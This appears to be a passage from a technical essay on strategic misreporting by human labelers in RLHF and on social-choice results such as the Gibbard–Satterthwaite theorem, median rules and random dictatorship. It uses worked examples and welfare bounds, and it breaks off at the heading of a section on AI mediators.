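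Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that labelers may have an incentive to misreport, and one of their examples suggests that this incentive might be strongest for a minority with strong preferences. A company trains an assistant for college applicants on its customers' feedback. Most customers are well off and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Because comparisons between responses don't record how much a preference matters to the person, the assistant learns to leave the grant out, even though poorer applicants may depend on it. A poorer applicant who understood this could mark the strongest competitor to a response that mentions the grant as worse than responses they like even less.

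Some developers take a majority vote among the labelers on each pair and train only on the winners. Halpern and colleagues explain that this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat by majority vote. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that this rule is manipulable too when there are three or more responses and a fixed tie-break.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of scores for each response, which exposes disagreement among labelers. They tested this on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model gave the harmful answer the higher score for 25% of these prompts. One version of their method, which used the low end of each response's range, did so for 13%. This is useful for safety but may make the incentive problem worse. If disagreement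 lowers a response's score, a few labelers could get a response rejected by pretending to hate it.

### Two labelers and a profitable lie

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study the incentives directly. They assume that labelers care only about d measurable features of a response, and that labeler i's utility from response a to prompt s is the weighted sum ⟨θᵢ, φ(s, a)⟩, where φ(s, a) lists the response's feature values and θᵢ lists the labeler's weights. Each of k labelers compares n pairs of responses. The goal is to maximize social welfare, defined as the labelers' average utility.

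Suppose the first feature is how concise a response is and the second is how well it cites its sources. Labeler 1 cares only about concision, with weights (1, 0), and labeler 2 cares only about sources, with weights (0, 1). Response a has features (1/2, 1/2) and response b has (3/4, 0). The training method, Pessimistic Social Welfare, estimates each labeler's weights and, given enough data, picks the response with the highest total score.

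| Labeler 1 reports | Apparent total for a | Apparent total for b | Choice | Labeler 1's true utility | Labeler 2's true utility | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), honest | 1 | 3/4 | a | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 1/2 | 3/4 | b | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 |

Labeler 1 has no opinion about sources but gains by pretending to dislike them, which cancels out labeler 2's wish for them.

The same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, a method that maximises the utility of the worst-off labeler. Suppose labeler 2's weights are now (1/2, 1/2). If both labelers are honest, the method picks a, which gives each of them 1/2. If labeler 1 instead reports (1, −1), a appears to give labeler 1 nothing, so the method switches to b. By appearing worst off under a, labeler 1 raises their own utility to 3/4 and lowers labeler 2's to 3/8.

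Labelers never write down weights, so they can misreport them only through their choices. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the algorithm infers how strongly people feel from how consistently they answer, so a labeler can exaggerate a preference by always answering in line with it. For example, when two responses differ by one unit of some feature, a labeler with a weight of 1 on that feature picks the preferred response about 73% of the time, while a labeler with a weight of 10 picks it more than 99.9% of the time.

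Kleine Buening and colleagues use this setting to define approximate strategy-proofness. A method is ε-strategy-proof if, for every labeler i, every set of labels from the others and every false list of weights θ̃ᵢ,

E[Jᵢ(honest labels)] ≥ E[Jᵢ(labels based on θ̃ᵢ)] − ε.

Jᵢ is labeler i's true utility from the trained model, and E is the average over the randomness in labeler i's answers. Setting ε to 0 gives exact strategy-proofness. In the table, labeler 1 gains 1/4 by lying, so that method isn't ε-strategy-proof for any ε below 1/4. The definition covers labelers who give every answer according to a false set of weights, but not those who flip particular labels afterward.

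A single liar can also do far more harm than in the table. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that one strategic labeler can make the policy learned by Pessimistic Social Welfare almost arbitrarily bad. In a version of their construction with round numbers, ten labelers have weights (1, 0, 0), an eleventh has (0, 1, 0), and no one's weight vector can be longer than 10. Response a has features (1, 0, 0) and b has (0, 0.01, 1.01). If everyone labels honestly, a wins, with a total utility of 10. Nobody cares about the third feature, but the eleventh labeler pretends to care only about it by reporting (0, 0, 10). Response b then appears to have a total utility of 10.1 and wins. The liar gains 0.01, and the true total falls from 10 to 0.01.

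The construction depends on the ten honest labelers having weak preferences, at a tenth of the permitted strength, which lets one exaggerator outweigh them all. The lie would have failed if their preferences had been as strong as permitted.

### Why exact strategy-proofness is expensive

A better algorithm could remove the incentive, but at a high price. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labelers, no strategy-proof RLHF method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable welfare. They do so by turning any such method into a voting rule:

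1. Take any election, and treat each candidate as a possible response with a feature of its own. Labelers can then value each response separately.
2. Turn each voter into a labeler whose utility is 1 from their first choice, just under 1 from their second, and close to 0 from the rest, in the order of their ranking.
3. Run the training method on these labelers and elect the candidate whose response it picks. If no labeler can gain by lying to the method, no voter can gain by lying in the election.
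4. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, this voting rule either has a dictator or can elect only two of the candidates.

Suppose there are five labelers and labeler 1 is the dictator. Labeler 1 ranks response a₁ first and a₂ second, while the other four rank a₂ first and a₁ last. The method picks a₁, which gives labeler 1 a utility of 1 and the others 0. Response a₂ would give the other four 1 each and labeler 1 almost 1, for a total of just under 5, so the dictatorial method achieves just over 20% of the best possible welfare. A method that can only pick between two fixed responses does even worse when all five labelers rank a third response first and value those two at almost nothing.

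This argument covers every deterministic method, regardless of how it processes the labels or how many it collects. It assumes that labelers may rank the responses in any order, that their pay doesn't depend on their answers, and that the method completely removes the incentive to lie. It also concerns the worst case, and when labelers mostly agree, even a dictator's choice can serve the group well.

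Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the bound to randomised methods using a later theorem by Gibbard. It shows that a strategy-proof randomised voting rule must be a lottery over dictatorships, in which one voter decides, and rules under which only two candidates can win. Suppose each of five labelers has a different favourite, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others, and all five value a compromise at 0.99. Choosing the compromise yields a total value of 4.95, but letting a randomly drawn labeler decide yields about 1. The full proof uses many possible compromises, so the two-candidate rules in the lottery rarely select the right one.

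The bound is less well established for randomised methods than for deterministic ones. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) borrows a theorem and states it for voting rules, which use only rankings, but a training method can also respond to how strongly people feel. The paper notes that nobody has yet explicitly characterised all the strategy-proof rules for people who judge lotteries by expected utility.

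### Single-peaked preferences and the median

The proof does not work if some rankings can never occur. The best-known case is Moulin's median rule, which needs the options to lie on a line and preferences to be single-peaked, meaning that everyone prefers the nearer of two points on the same side of their favourite.

Suppose five people share an assistant and have to choose how cautious it should be on a scale from 0 to 10. Their preferred levels are 1, 3, 4, 8 and 9. If the assistant uses the mean, the level is 5, and the person who prefers 8 can raise it to 5.4 by claiming to want 10. If it uses the median, the level is 4, and claiming 10 changes nothing. Claiming 2 would lower the median to 3, which is further from what this person wants.

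Given the other four reports, the person at 8 can bring about any outcome from 3 to 4. Reporting honestly produces 4, the best of these outcomes for that person. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply, because its proof relies on rankings such as 0 first, 10 second and 5 last, which single-peaked preferences rule out.

### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Kleine Buening and colleagues adapt the median to RLHF in an algorithm called the Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the list of weights that best explains a labeler's answers. The algorithm works as follows:

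1. It estimates each labeler's weights separately, so it needs to know who gave which label.
2. It draws a confidence set around each estimate, large enough to contain the weights behind that labeler's answers with high probability.
3. It picks one list of weights from each labeler's set and takes the median weight on each feature. Doing this in every possible way gives a set of candidate medians.
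4. It rates each policy, meaning each way the chatbot could behave, by its value under the least favourable of these medians. This is the pessimistic part.
5. It returns the policy with the best rating.

The guarantees depend on what Kleine Buening and colleagues call the hyperrectangle assumption. It requires the average feature values that the possible policies can produce to fill a box, so developers can set each feature anywhere in its range without affecting the others.

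When the possible feature values form a box, the best policy for a given list of weights sets each feature to its maximum if the weight is positive and to its minimum if the weight is negative. Only the sign of each feature's median weight matters, and with an odd number of labelers that is the sign most of them reported. If the algorithm knew everyone's reported weights exactly, it would amount to a separate majority vote on each feature, between more of it and less of it. Such a vote gives nobody a reason to lie, and a weight of 10 counts no more than a weight of 1.

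Without the box, labelers can again gain by misreporting. Suppose the only possible responses are a and b from the table, and three labelers have weights (1, 0.4), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0). The median weights are 0.5 and 0.4, so response a wins with a score of 0.45 to 0.375. Under the first labeler's own weights, b scores 0.75 and a scores 0.7, so this labeler slightly prefers b. If this labeler reports (1, 0) instead, the second median falls to 0 and b wins.

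When the algorithm has to estimate the weights from labels, it is only approximately strategy-proof. With probability at least 1 − δ, labeler i's gain from misreporting is at most

C · κᵢ · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n),

where C is a constant and κᵢ is larger the worse the labeler's pairs cover the features that the possible policies could show. Labelers can't influence κᵢ, because it depends on which pairs they see and not on how they answer. Quadrupling the number of comparisons per labeler roughly halves the bound. Some incentive remains because the algorithm may mistake a small positive weight for a negative one, and a labeler can guard against this by exaggerating. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that this kind of exaggeration doesn't weaken their welfare guarantee.

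That guarantee limits how far average utility can fall short of the best possible, again with probability at least 1 − δ:

shortfall ≤ C · √(d · log(k/δ) / k) + C · k · κ* · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n).

Here κ* measures how poorly the labelers' pairs cover the best policy. The first term is the loss from using medians instead of means, and it shrinks as more labelers join. The second is the loss from estimating weights from a limited number of labels, and it grows with the number of labelers, k. With ten times as many labelers, each would have to answer about a hundred times as many comparisons to keep the second term the same size.

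The first term relies on a lemma that the median weight approaches the mean weight as the number of labelers grows. This is true when opinions are spread symmetrically, but it can fail when they are lopsided. Suppose three equally large groups have weights (−3, 1, 1), (1, −3, 1) and (1, 1, −3), and each feature can range from −1 to 1. The median weight on every feature is 1 however many labelers there are, so the algorithm sets all three features to 1, and everyone's utility is −1. Setting them all to −1 would have given everyone a utility of 1.

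The median rule is hard to manipulate because it doesn't account for how strongly people feel. For the same reason, it can pick an outcome that every labeler likes less than another available one, so it lacks efficiency as well as generality. The poorer applicants in the Pell Grant example would do no better under the median rule than under the Borda count.

### How well the assumptions fit language models

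The box assumption fits a language model poorly, because many of the features people care about conflict. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model only on helpfulness labels, and it scored the harmful answer higher for 52% of jailbreak prompts. Another, trained only on harmlessness labels, did so for under 4%, but when given two answers to an ordinary question, it was no better than chance at identifying the one people had found more helpful. No answer to a dangerous request can score at the top of both scales, so developers can't set helpfulness and harmlessness independently. Length and detail are similarly linked.

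The linear model is also a simplification. It matches one way of building a reward model that Halpern and colleagues describe, in which developers keep a language model's internal features fixed and train only a final layer of weights on top. In many settings, developers train the features as well. Fixed features can also cause ordinary reward training to fail even when no labeler lies. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem by Luise Ge and others that the resulting reward model can score one response above another that every labeler prefers.

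The welfare bound also depends on the number of features, through d/k. Wojtowicz and colleagues analysed the preferences of 2,387 people over chatbot responses using 15 interpretable features, which makes √(d/k) about 0.08, before the constant and the logarithm. A language model can have several thousand internal features. With 4,000 features and the same number of people, √(d/k) would be about 1.3, and the bound would guarantee very little. Wojtowicz and colleagues chose 15 features for ease of exposition and do not suggest that so few would be enough in practice.

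All of this assumes that labelers have settled preferences to report or misreport. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that on complex, value-laden questions they often don't. If someone's answers express no stable preference, there is no true list of weights to compare their labels with, so strategy-proofness has no clear meaning in their case.

The median approach seems best suited to a few settings that developers can adjust separately, such as formality or the use of humour. For the rest of a chatbot's behaviour, the theorems are more useful as a source of design ideas than as a guarantee of strategy-proofness.

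### Later work on strategic labelers

Wojtowicz and colleagues keep the linear utilities but not the box. They treat a chatbot's work as a long series of choices between two responses, with labelers voting on each choice. They prove that any such system is strategy-proof if an extra vote for a response never makes it less likely to win and a unanimous vote always decides. This again avoids the impossibility theorems by limiting each vote to two options, here one prompt at a time. The result doesn't carry over directly to open-ended prompts, which have far more than two possible responses.

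In the same model, ordinary pooled RLHF approaches strategy-proofness as the noise in labelers' answers falls to zero, because the chatbot then acts as if it consulted a randomly chosen labeler each time. This is compatible with the earlier findings because they concern different systems. Siththaranjan and colleagues' result concerns a chatbot that always gives the highest-scoring of many responses, and the methods that Kleine Buening and colleagues manipulate take account of how strongly people feel. Real chatbots fall somewhere between consulting a random labeler and always giving the highest-scoring response. Halpern and colleagues note that the harder developers optimise against the reward model, the more the chatbot concentrates on high-scoring responses. This should restore the incentive to bury a rival response.

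*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a method that gives groups of labelers influence in proportion to their size. The method is not strategy-proof, but it limits how much a group can gain by misreporting. It assumes that each group cares only about how often the chatbot gives the group's favourite response. In that case, a group does best by naming its favourite honestly, though it may still gain by misreporting the rest of its ranking.

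Other schemes pay labelers in ways that give them a reason to answer honestly. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) describes one, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists older ones. But Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real applications.

Labelers may also misreport out of laziness. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan model labelers who choose both how much effort to make and whether to tell the truth. For contractors with no stake in how the chatbot behaves, low effort is probably the bigger problem. Strategic lying is a more plausible risk when the labelers are users, activists or companies who will be affected by the result. How common strategic lying is in practice is still an open question, since Kleine Buening and colleagues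 prove theorems but report no experiments.

Developers could test a training method by searching for the lie about preferences that would benefit a person most, then measuring how much better off that person would be than if they had told the truth. Economists call this gain regret. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) review auction systems that researchers train to keep regret low, and warn that a search that misses the best lie underestimates regret.

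## Answering as a randomly chosen person would, and what it costs in welfare

Random dictatorship settles a disagreement by drawing one of the people at random and doing what that person most prefers. It gives nobody a reason to lie and gives everybody the same chance of deciding. A chatbot can follow this rule without a draw by giving each answer in proportion to the number of people who most prefer it, and pooled RLHF sometimes produces such a chatbot. But random dictatorship never selects a compromise that is nobody's first choice. In four sets of real choices, the measured loss was 16% to 42% of the achievable gain in welfare, and in theory it can be far larger.

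### Gibbard's theorem on voting with chance

In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (1977), Gibbard extended the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to rules that turn people's rankings into a lottery, which gives each option a probability of winning. Such a rule is strategy-proof if nobody can ever raise their expected utility by submitting a false ranking. Gibbard proved that every strategy-proof rule of this kind is a random mixture of unilateral rules, under which only one fixed person's ranking affects the result, and duple rules, under which only two fixed options can win.

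Gibbard gave three examples of strategy-proof rules and called them unattractive. A group can put all the ballots in a hat, draw one and choose its top option. It can draw two options at random and hold a majority vote between them. Or it can flip a coin to decide which of these two procedures to use. The theorem shows that every other strategy-proof rule resembles these. If a mediator uses the ballots to pick out the few best options in some sensible way and then chooses among them by lot, its rule is not strategy-proof.

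Requiring efficiency narrows the set of possible rules further. Suppose there are at least three options, and the rule must never give any chance to an option that everyone ranks below another. A duple rule fails this test whenever everyone prefers some third option to its two candidates. A unilateral rule fails if it can give the person in charge something other than their favourite, since everyone else might share that person's ranking. Only mixtures of dictatorships remain, a corollary that Gibbard credits to Hugo Sonnenschein. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (Brandl, 2015) notes that the only one of these mixtures that treats everyone equally gives each person the same chance of being the dictator.

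Honesty is best under random dictatorship because your report matters only if you are drawn, and in that case you get whatever you named as your favourite.

Drawing a person at random gives everyone an equal chance of deciding only if the mediator counts people correctly. Someone who registers twice doubles their chance. The theorem also assumes that nobody is indifferent between options. When the chosen person has several favourites, the mediator can draw a second person to choose among them, then a third if necessary. Brandl notes that this extension is still strategy-proof and avoids options that everyone likes less than some other option.

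### A compromise that never wins

Ana, Ben and Carla have to choose one of four plans. Ana's favourite is A, Ben's is B and Carla's is C. Each favourite is worth 1 to the person who likes it and 0 to the other two. Plan D is everyone's second choice and is worth 0.9 to each of them.

Random dictatorship never picks D. Each person has a one in three chance of getting 1, so the expected total is 1, while D would give a total of 2.7. All three would swap the lottery for D before the draw, but afterwards the winner would refuse because they prefer their own favourite. Random dictatorship is therefore efficient after the draw but inefficient before it.

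Gibbard proved that with three or more options, the only strategy-proof rule that is efficient before the draw is an outright dictatorship. The proof uses a compromise like D, which can be much worse than people's favourites. In this example, all three people would prefer D to the lottery if they valued it above 1/3.

A designer could give D a chance by drawing a person and then flipping a coin between that person's first and second choices. People still can't gain by lying, D wins half the time, and the expected total rises to 1.85. But if all three had the same favourite, this rule would still pick someone's second choice half the time. *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* (2022) proves that, in general, the more strictly a strategy-proof rule avoids options that everyone likes less than some other option, the closer it must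 be to a random dictatorship.

Knowing in advance that people's second choices are nearly as good as their first doesn't help much either. *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (2025) considers rules that only have to be strategy-proof for people with certain utilities. Suppose a group of n people wants an option to win whenever all but one of them rank it first. If the gap in value between a person's first and second choices is at most 1/(n − 2) of the gap between their second and third (a third of it, for a group of five), no efficient rule can guarantee this without rewarding some lie.

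### One vector for a chatbot's effect on everyone

Wojtowicz and colleagues bring random dictatorship to chatbots. Their model keeps the linear utilities of the last section, and each prompt offers two possible responses. Let α be the list of feature differences between the two responses to a prompt. A chatbot with weights θ gives the first response with probability σ(α·θ), with σ as in the Bradley–Terry model. The chatbot's impact vector is

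ψ(θ) = average over prompts of α · (σ(α·θ) − ½).

The vector ψ(θ) measures how much more of each feature the chatbot delivers than a coin flip between the two responses would. Person i's gain over the coin flip is θᵢ · ψ(θ), where θᵢ lists that person's weights on the features.

Suppose half of all prompts offer a choice between a concise and a long-winded response, and the other half between a well-sourced and a poorly sourced one. In each choice, the two responses differ by one unit in the relevant quality. A chatbot that gives the concise response 90% of the time and the well-sourced one 60% of the time has the impact vector (½ × 0.4, ½ × 0.1), or (0.2, 0.05). Someone with weights (1, 0), who cares only about concision, gains 0.2. Someone with weights (1, 2) gains 0.2 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.3.

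Welfare is linear in this vector, so doubling the impact doubles everyone's gain or loss, and the group's average gain is its average weights multiplied by the impact. Welfare isn't linear in the chatbot's own weights, because σ flattens out as they grow. The set of achievable impacts is convex, meaning any mixture of two achievable impacts is achievable. A single chatbot can therefore give each person the same expected welfare as a lottery between several chatbots.

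The simplest way to use this set-up is to hold a vote on each prompt. As the last section mentioned, this is strategy-proof if an extra vote for a response never makes that response less likely to win. This holds because a person's welfare adds up prompt by prompt, each vote affects only its own prompt, and the votes don't record how strongly anyone feels. Majority voting meets this condition, and so does giving each response in proportion to its votes, which has the same average effect as drawing a person for each prompt. Gibbard's theorem doesn't rule out majority voting here because linear utilities are a much smaller domain than all possible rankings.

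### Turning the lottery into a single model

Suppose Ana likes both concise and well-sourced responses, with weights (1, 1). Ben likes concise responses but dislikes sources, with weights (1, −1), and Carla likes sources but dislikes concise responses, with weights (−1, 1). If a randomly chosen member of this group answered each prompt, the concise response would appear two times in three, and so would the well-sourced one. A chatbot with a weight of 0.69 on each feature produces the same frequencies, because σ(0.69) is about 2/3. It doesn't need a separate model for each person or a random draw of names, because it already samples its responses at random.

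Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this works in general. Each impact inside the achievable set corresponds to exactly one list of weights, apart from differences that no prompt could reveal. Developers can only approximate impacts on the edge of the set. For example, if everyone agrees on the response to some type of prompt, a chatbot would need infinitely large weights to always give that response.

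The single model matches the lottery's average effect, but not necessarily its answer to each prompt. With many prompts and few features, it may give the majority's answer more often than the lottery would on one topic and less often on another. Under linear utilities these differences cancel out and nobody minds them, but a real user who cares about one topic in particular might.

The example also shows the welfare loss. The chatbot that is best for this group on average always gives the concise and the well-sourced response, for an average gain of 1/6 over coin flips. The compiled lottery gains 1/18, a third as much. A majority vote on each prompt would have selected the best chatbot and is just as strategy-proof. Majority voting does well here because everyone feels equally strongly.

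### When the losses have no limit

Now suppose nine people would slightly prefer a chatbot to leave out a safety warning, with a weight of −1 each, and a tenth person badly needs it, with a weight of 10. Compared with a coin flip, always including the warning raises the group's total by 0.5, random dictatorship lowers it by 0.4 because it includes the warning only one time in ten, and majority voting lowers it by 0.5 because it never includes the warning.

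Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, whatever each person's chance of being drawn, there are preferences for which random dictatorship achieves an arbitrarily small share of the best possible gain, so its worst-case distortion is unbounded. Their proof sets one person's strong preference against everyone else's weak opposing ones so that the two sides cancel exactly. The only remaining gain comes from a small interest that everyone shares, and whoever is drawn almost entirely ignores it to pursue their side of the bigger disagreement. The result requires at least two people whose welfare counts.

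The same paper also shows that the loss is at most a constant times the average distance between individuals' weights and the group's average weights, so random dictatorship loses little welfare when the group's members mostly agree.

### Measured losses in four sets of choices

To measure the losses in practice, Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated people's weights from real choices between pairs of options. Participants had chosen which of two patients should receive a kidney, which recipient should get donated food, whom to save in trolley problems, and which of two chatbot responses was better. The food data came from 19 people involved in 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh programme, and the chatbot data from 2,387 annotators. For each dataset, the team computed how far an equal-chance random dictatorship fell short of the best possible average gain over coin flips.

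| Choices | Welfare loss | Majority margin | Choices the linear model predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 | 87.8% |
| Chatbot responses | 26.0% | 0.60 | 74.5% |
| Food distribution | 31.0% | 0.52 | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 | 60.1% |

The majority margin is the share of people on the larger side minus the share on the smaller side, averaged over all the comparisons. A margin of 0.60 means an average split of 80 to 20. As expected, the loss is smaller where people agree more.

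The losses are also smaller than the margins alone would imply. If 80% of people prefer a response, random dictatorship gives it 80% of the time, which is 60% of the way from a coin flip to always giving it. If every comparison mattered equally, a margin of 0.60 would therefore mean a loss of 40%, but the measured loss for chatbot responses is 26%. The other three datasets show the same pattern. People must have agreed more on the comparisons where more was at stake, which is the opposite of the safety-warning example.

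These figures are uncertain. The last column shows how often each person's estimated weights predicted choices that the team had held back. For trolley problems, the weights did only slightly better than chance. Noisy estimates can make a group look more divided than it is, so the 41.8% may be too high. Calculating the best possible outcome also requires comparing how strongly different people feel, which the team could infer only from how consistently each person answered.

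When the team assumed that people choose with little noise, random dictatorship did spread welfare more evenly on these data than pooled RLHF or the welfare-maximising model. Even so, all three left some of the chatbot annotators worse off than coin flips would have. The team proposes maximising welfare while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. This gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below the minimum, so it seems likely to reward people for pretending to be badly off, as MaxMin-RLHF does.

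### How RLHF can be both strategy-proof and manipulable

Pooled RLHF is closely related to random dictatorship. At the best-fitting weights, the average amount of each feature in the chatbot's responses exactly matches the average in the labels. Its impact is therefore the same as if it picked a labeler at random for each prompt and copied that person's label. This assumes that the mix of prompts is the same in training and in use, and that the chatbot samples each response with the probability the reward model assigns to it.

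If labels are noiseless, meaning that labelers always mark the response they prefer, this amounts to giving each response with probability proportional to its votes, which is strategy-proof. If the mix of labelers is also the same for every prompt, it is a random dictatorship in which each labeler's chance of being chosen depends on how many labels they supplied. If a company recruits most of its labelers from one country, its model will usually answer as someone from that country would.

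Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the same procedure is manipulable when labels are noisy. A labeler with a weight of 1 on concision honestly marks the more concise response 73% of the time, which is 23 percentage points above an even split. By always marking it, they could raise that margin to 50 points and more than double their influence on the chatbot. Any exaggeration of this kind benefits the labeler, and greater exaggeration always benefits them more.

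Always marking the preferred response is an odd sort of lie, because the labeler never marks a response they like less. It is misreporting if labels should show how strongly people feel, since it overstates weak preferences, but it is honest if labels should only show which response people prefer. When every labeler does it, the result is a random dictatorship, and information about how strong their preferences are is lost.

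The earlier findings of manipulation involve different procedures.

| Procedure | How the chatbot answers | A lie that pays |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled RLHF, noiseless labels | Chooses between two responses in proportion to their votes | None |
| Pooled RLHF, noisy labels | Samples between two responses | Always marking the preferred response |
| Pooled RLHF as a Borda count | Always gives the highest-scoring of several responses | Burying a rival |
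| Pessimistic Social Welfare and MaxMin-RLHF | Optimises separate estimates of each labeler's weights | Feigning a strong opinion |

The labels in the last section's Borda example were also noiseless, but burying A worked because the chatbot always gave the highest-scoring response. If the chatbot had answered each pair in proportion to the votes, the false label would have made it give C more often when choosing between A and C, which the person burying A would not have wanted. Noiseless labels wouldn't make Pessimistic Social Welfare or MaxMin-RLHF strategy-proof, since both methods weigh how strongly people appear to feel.

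Developers have good reasons to train a chatbot to prefer high-scoring responses, even though this again gives labelers an incentive to underrate responses that compete with their favorite. If one labeler in twenty wanted a dangerous response, a chatbot that answered in proportion to the votes would give it one time in twenty. Random dictatorship suits matters of taste better than questions where a minority's answer could do serious harm.

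### What the general theory guarantees

Computer scientists have studied in many other settings how much welfare is lost by requiring strategy-proofness. They usually measure this by the approximation ratio, the share of the best achievable welfare that a mechanism secures in the worst case. Ariel Procaccia and Moshe Tennenholtz shaped later research on mechanisms without payments. One problem they studied is where to put a facility on a line to minimize the longest distance anyone has to travel.

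Suppose two people live at 0 and 1, and the goal is to choose a location that minimises the longest distance either must travel. The midpoint is best, with a longest distance of ½, but each person could pull it closer by claiming to live further out. Always choosing the leftmost reported location is strategy-proof but gives a longest distance of 1, twice the best. A lottery that picks each end with probability ¼ and the midpoint with probability ½ is also strategy-proof, and its longest distance averages ¾, or 1.5 times the best. If the person at 0 claims to live at −0.2, the midpoint moves 0.1 closer to them and the left end moves 0.2 further away, but the midpoint is twice as likely to be picked, so the two effects cancel.

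In 2010 Procaccia asked whether randomized rules could get around the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem by approximating well-known voting rules. The approximation ratios of such rules need careful reading. Under the Borda count, for example, the average option always has half the maximum possible score, so a mediator that picked an option at random without looking at any ballots would still achieve, on average, at least half the best achievable score.

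Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2013), in *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting*, used a more demanding measure, the total of people's utilities. Each person's utilities run from 0 for their least preferred option to 1 for their favourite, with no ties. Under range voting, people report these numbers and the option with the highest total wins. This maximises total utility if everyone is honest, but it is easy to manipulate.

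With m options and enough voters, random dictatorship guarantees only about 1/m of the best possible total welfare, no better than picking an option at random. The worst case is a larger version of Ana, Ben and Carla's problem, in which voters' favourites are spread over m − 1 options and everyone values the remaining one at nearly 1. A majority vote between two randomly drawn options guarantees even less, about 1/m².

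Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen improved on this with a strategy-proof rule that picks an option at random three times in four, and otherwise draws a random person and picks at random from that person's top √m options, which gives popular second choices a chance. The rule guarantees at least 0.37/m^(3/4) of the best total. They also proved that no strategy-proof rule based on rankings can guarantee more than about 5/m^(2/3) when there are at least 20 options and enough voters. They report that a follow-up by Lee (2019), *Maximization of Relative Social Welfare on Truthful Cardinal Voting Schemes*, gives a rule that matches this limit up to a constant factor.

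The guarantees are better with only three options. Random dictatorship guarantees about half the best total in a large group, and the best strategy-proof rule based on rankings guarantees between 0.616 and 0.641 of the best total. A rule that also uses how much people value each option can do slightly better, and one that consults a single random voter guarantees more than 0.660. But no strategy-proof rule of any kind can guarantee 0.94 once there are three options and three voters.

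With n people, random dictatorship's expected total welfare is at least 1/n of the best possible total, however many options there are, which limits the welfare loss in small groups. Each person has at least a 1/n chance of getting an outcome worth 1 to them, so the expected total is at least 1, and the best possible total is at most n. The 1/n bound matches the 1/k ceiling on strategy-proof RLHF with k labelers.

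### Distances give a much better guarantee

In *Randomized Social Choice Functions Under Metric Preferences*, Anshelevich and Postl (2015) assumed instead that people and options are points in a space, and that an option is worse for a person the farther away it is. They proved that with n people, random dictatorship gives an expected total distance between the people and the chosen option of at most 3 − 2/n times the lowest possible total.

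The bound follows from the triangle inequality. Suppose D is the best option and the draw falls on Ana, whose favourite is A. Ben's distance to A is at most the length of the route from Ben to D, then to Ana, then to A. Since Ana is at least as close to A as to D, that route is no longer than Ben's distance to D plus twice Ana's distance to D. The same holds for everyone else except Ana, whose own distance is no greater than it would be under D. Adding up these distances and averaging over all possible draws gives an expected total of at most 3 − 2/n times the total for D.

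The bound is exact. If three people are each at distance 1 from both D and their own favourite, and at distance 3 from the others' favourites, the total distance to D is 3. Random dictatorship picks one person's favourite, and the total distance to it is 1 + 3 + 3 = 7, which is 7/3 times as much.

Deterministic rules can't guarantee a distortion below 3. Suppose half of a group prefers X, half prefers Y, and the rule chooses Y. The first half may be exactly at X and the second half almost midway between the two, which makes the group's total distance from Y nearly three times its total distance from X. *Metric Distortion Bounds for Randomized Social Choice* (2021) explains that even randomized rules can't guarantee a distortion below 2 in this two-option example.

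Random dictatorship does even better when people clearly prefer their first choice to their second. If everyone's distance to their first choice is less than α times their distance to their second, the bound falls to 2 + α − 2/n. If everyone's distance to their first choice is zero, as in a committee choosing one of its members as leader, the bound is 2 − 2/n.

Frank (2026), in *An improved bound for the randomized metric distortion problem*, achieves a distortion of 5/2 for groups of any size, and the best known lower bound is 2.1126. But Frank's rule is not strategy-proof. It never picks an option that everyone ranks below another, so by Gibbard's corollary it could be strategy-proof only if it were a mixture of dictatorships. Such a mixture picks only options that someone ranks first, whereas in one of Frank's examples the rule gives a 50% chance to an option that nobody ranks first.

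### Why the bounds differ so much

Random dictatorship's welfare ratio can be near 3, worsen with every added option, or have no limit, depending on the assumptions about what people want.

| What people's preferences look like | Worst case for random dictatorship |
|---|---|
| Costs are distances in a shared space | Total cost is 3 − 2/n times the lowest possible |
| Utilities run from 0 to 1 for everyone | About 1/m of the best total in large groups, and never below 1/n |
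| Linear utilities of any strength, compared with a coin flip | No guaranteed share of the best gain |

Distances limit how much people can disagree. If Ana and Ben are both close to D, and Ana is also close to her favourite, then her favourite can't be very far from Ben. In the range-voting model, by contrast, Ben can value D at nearly 1 and Ana's favourite at 0. No one can lose more than 1 in that model, but in the model of Wojtowicz and colleagues one person may care a thousand times more than another. Measuring gains against a coin flip makes the ratio even more extreme, because one side's gains can cancel the other's losses and leave a best possible gain close to zero.

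The distance model seems reasonable for choosing a meeting place or a position on a political scale. It fits poorly when two parties could both accept a compromise but each finds the other's first choice worthless, as is common in negotiations. When stakes differ greatly between people, the welfare loss can be unbounded, although the four datasets suggest such cases may be less common than the theory allows.

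All these figures are also averages over the random draw of a person. A chatbot that answers thousands of prompts draws often enough that each user gets roughly their share, but a mediator that settles a single dispute draws only once, and whoever loses the draw may get nothing they wanted.

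## An AI mediator between two people in a dispute

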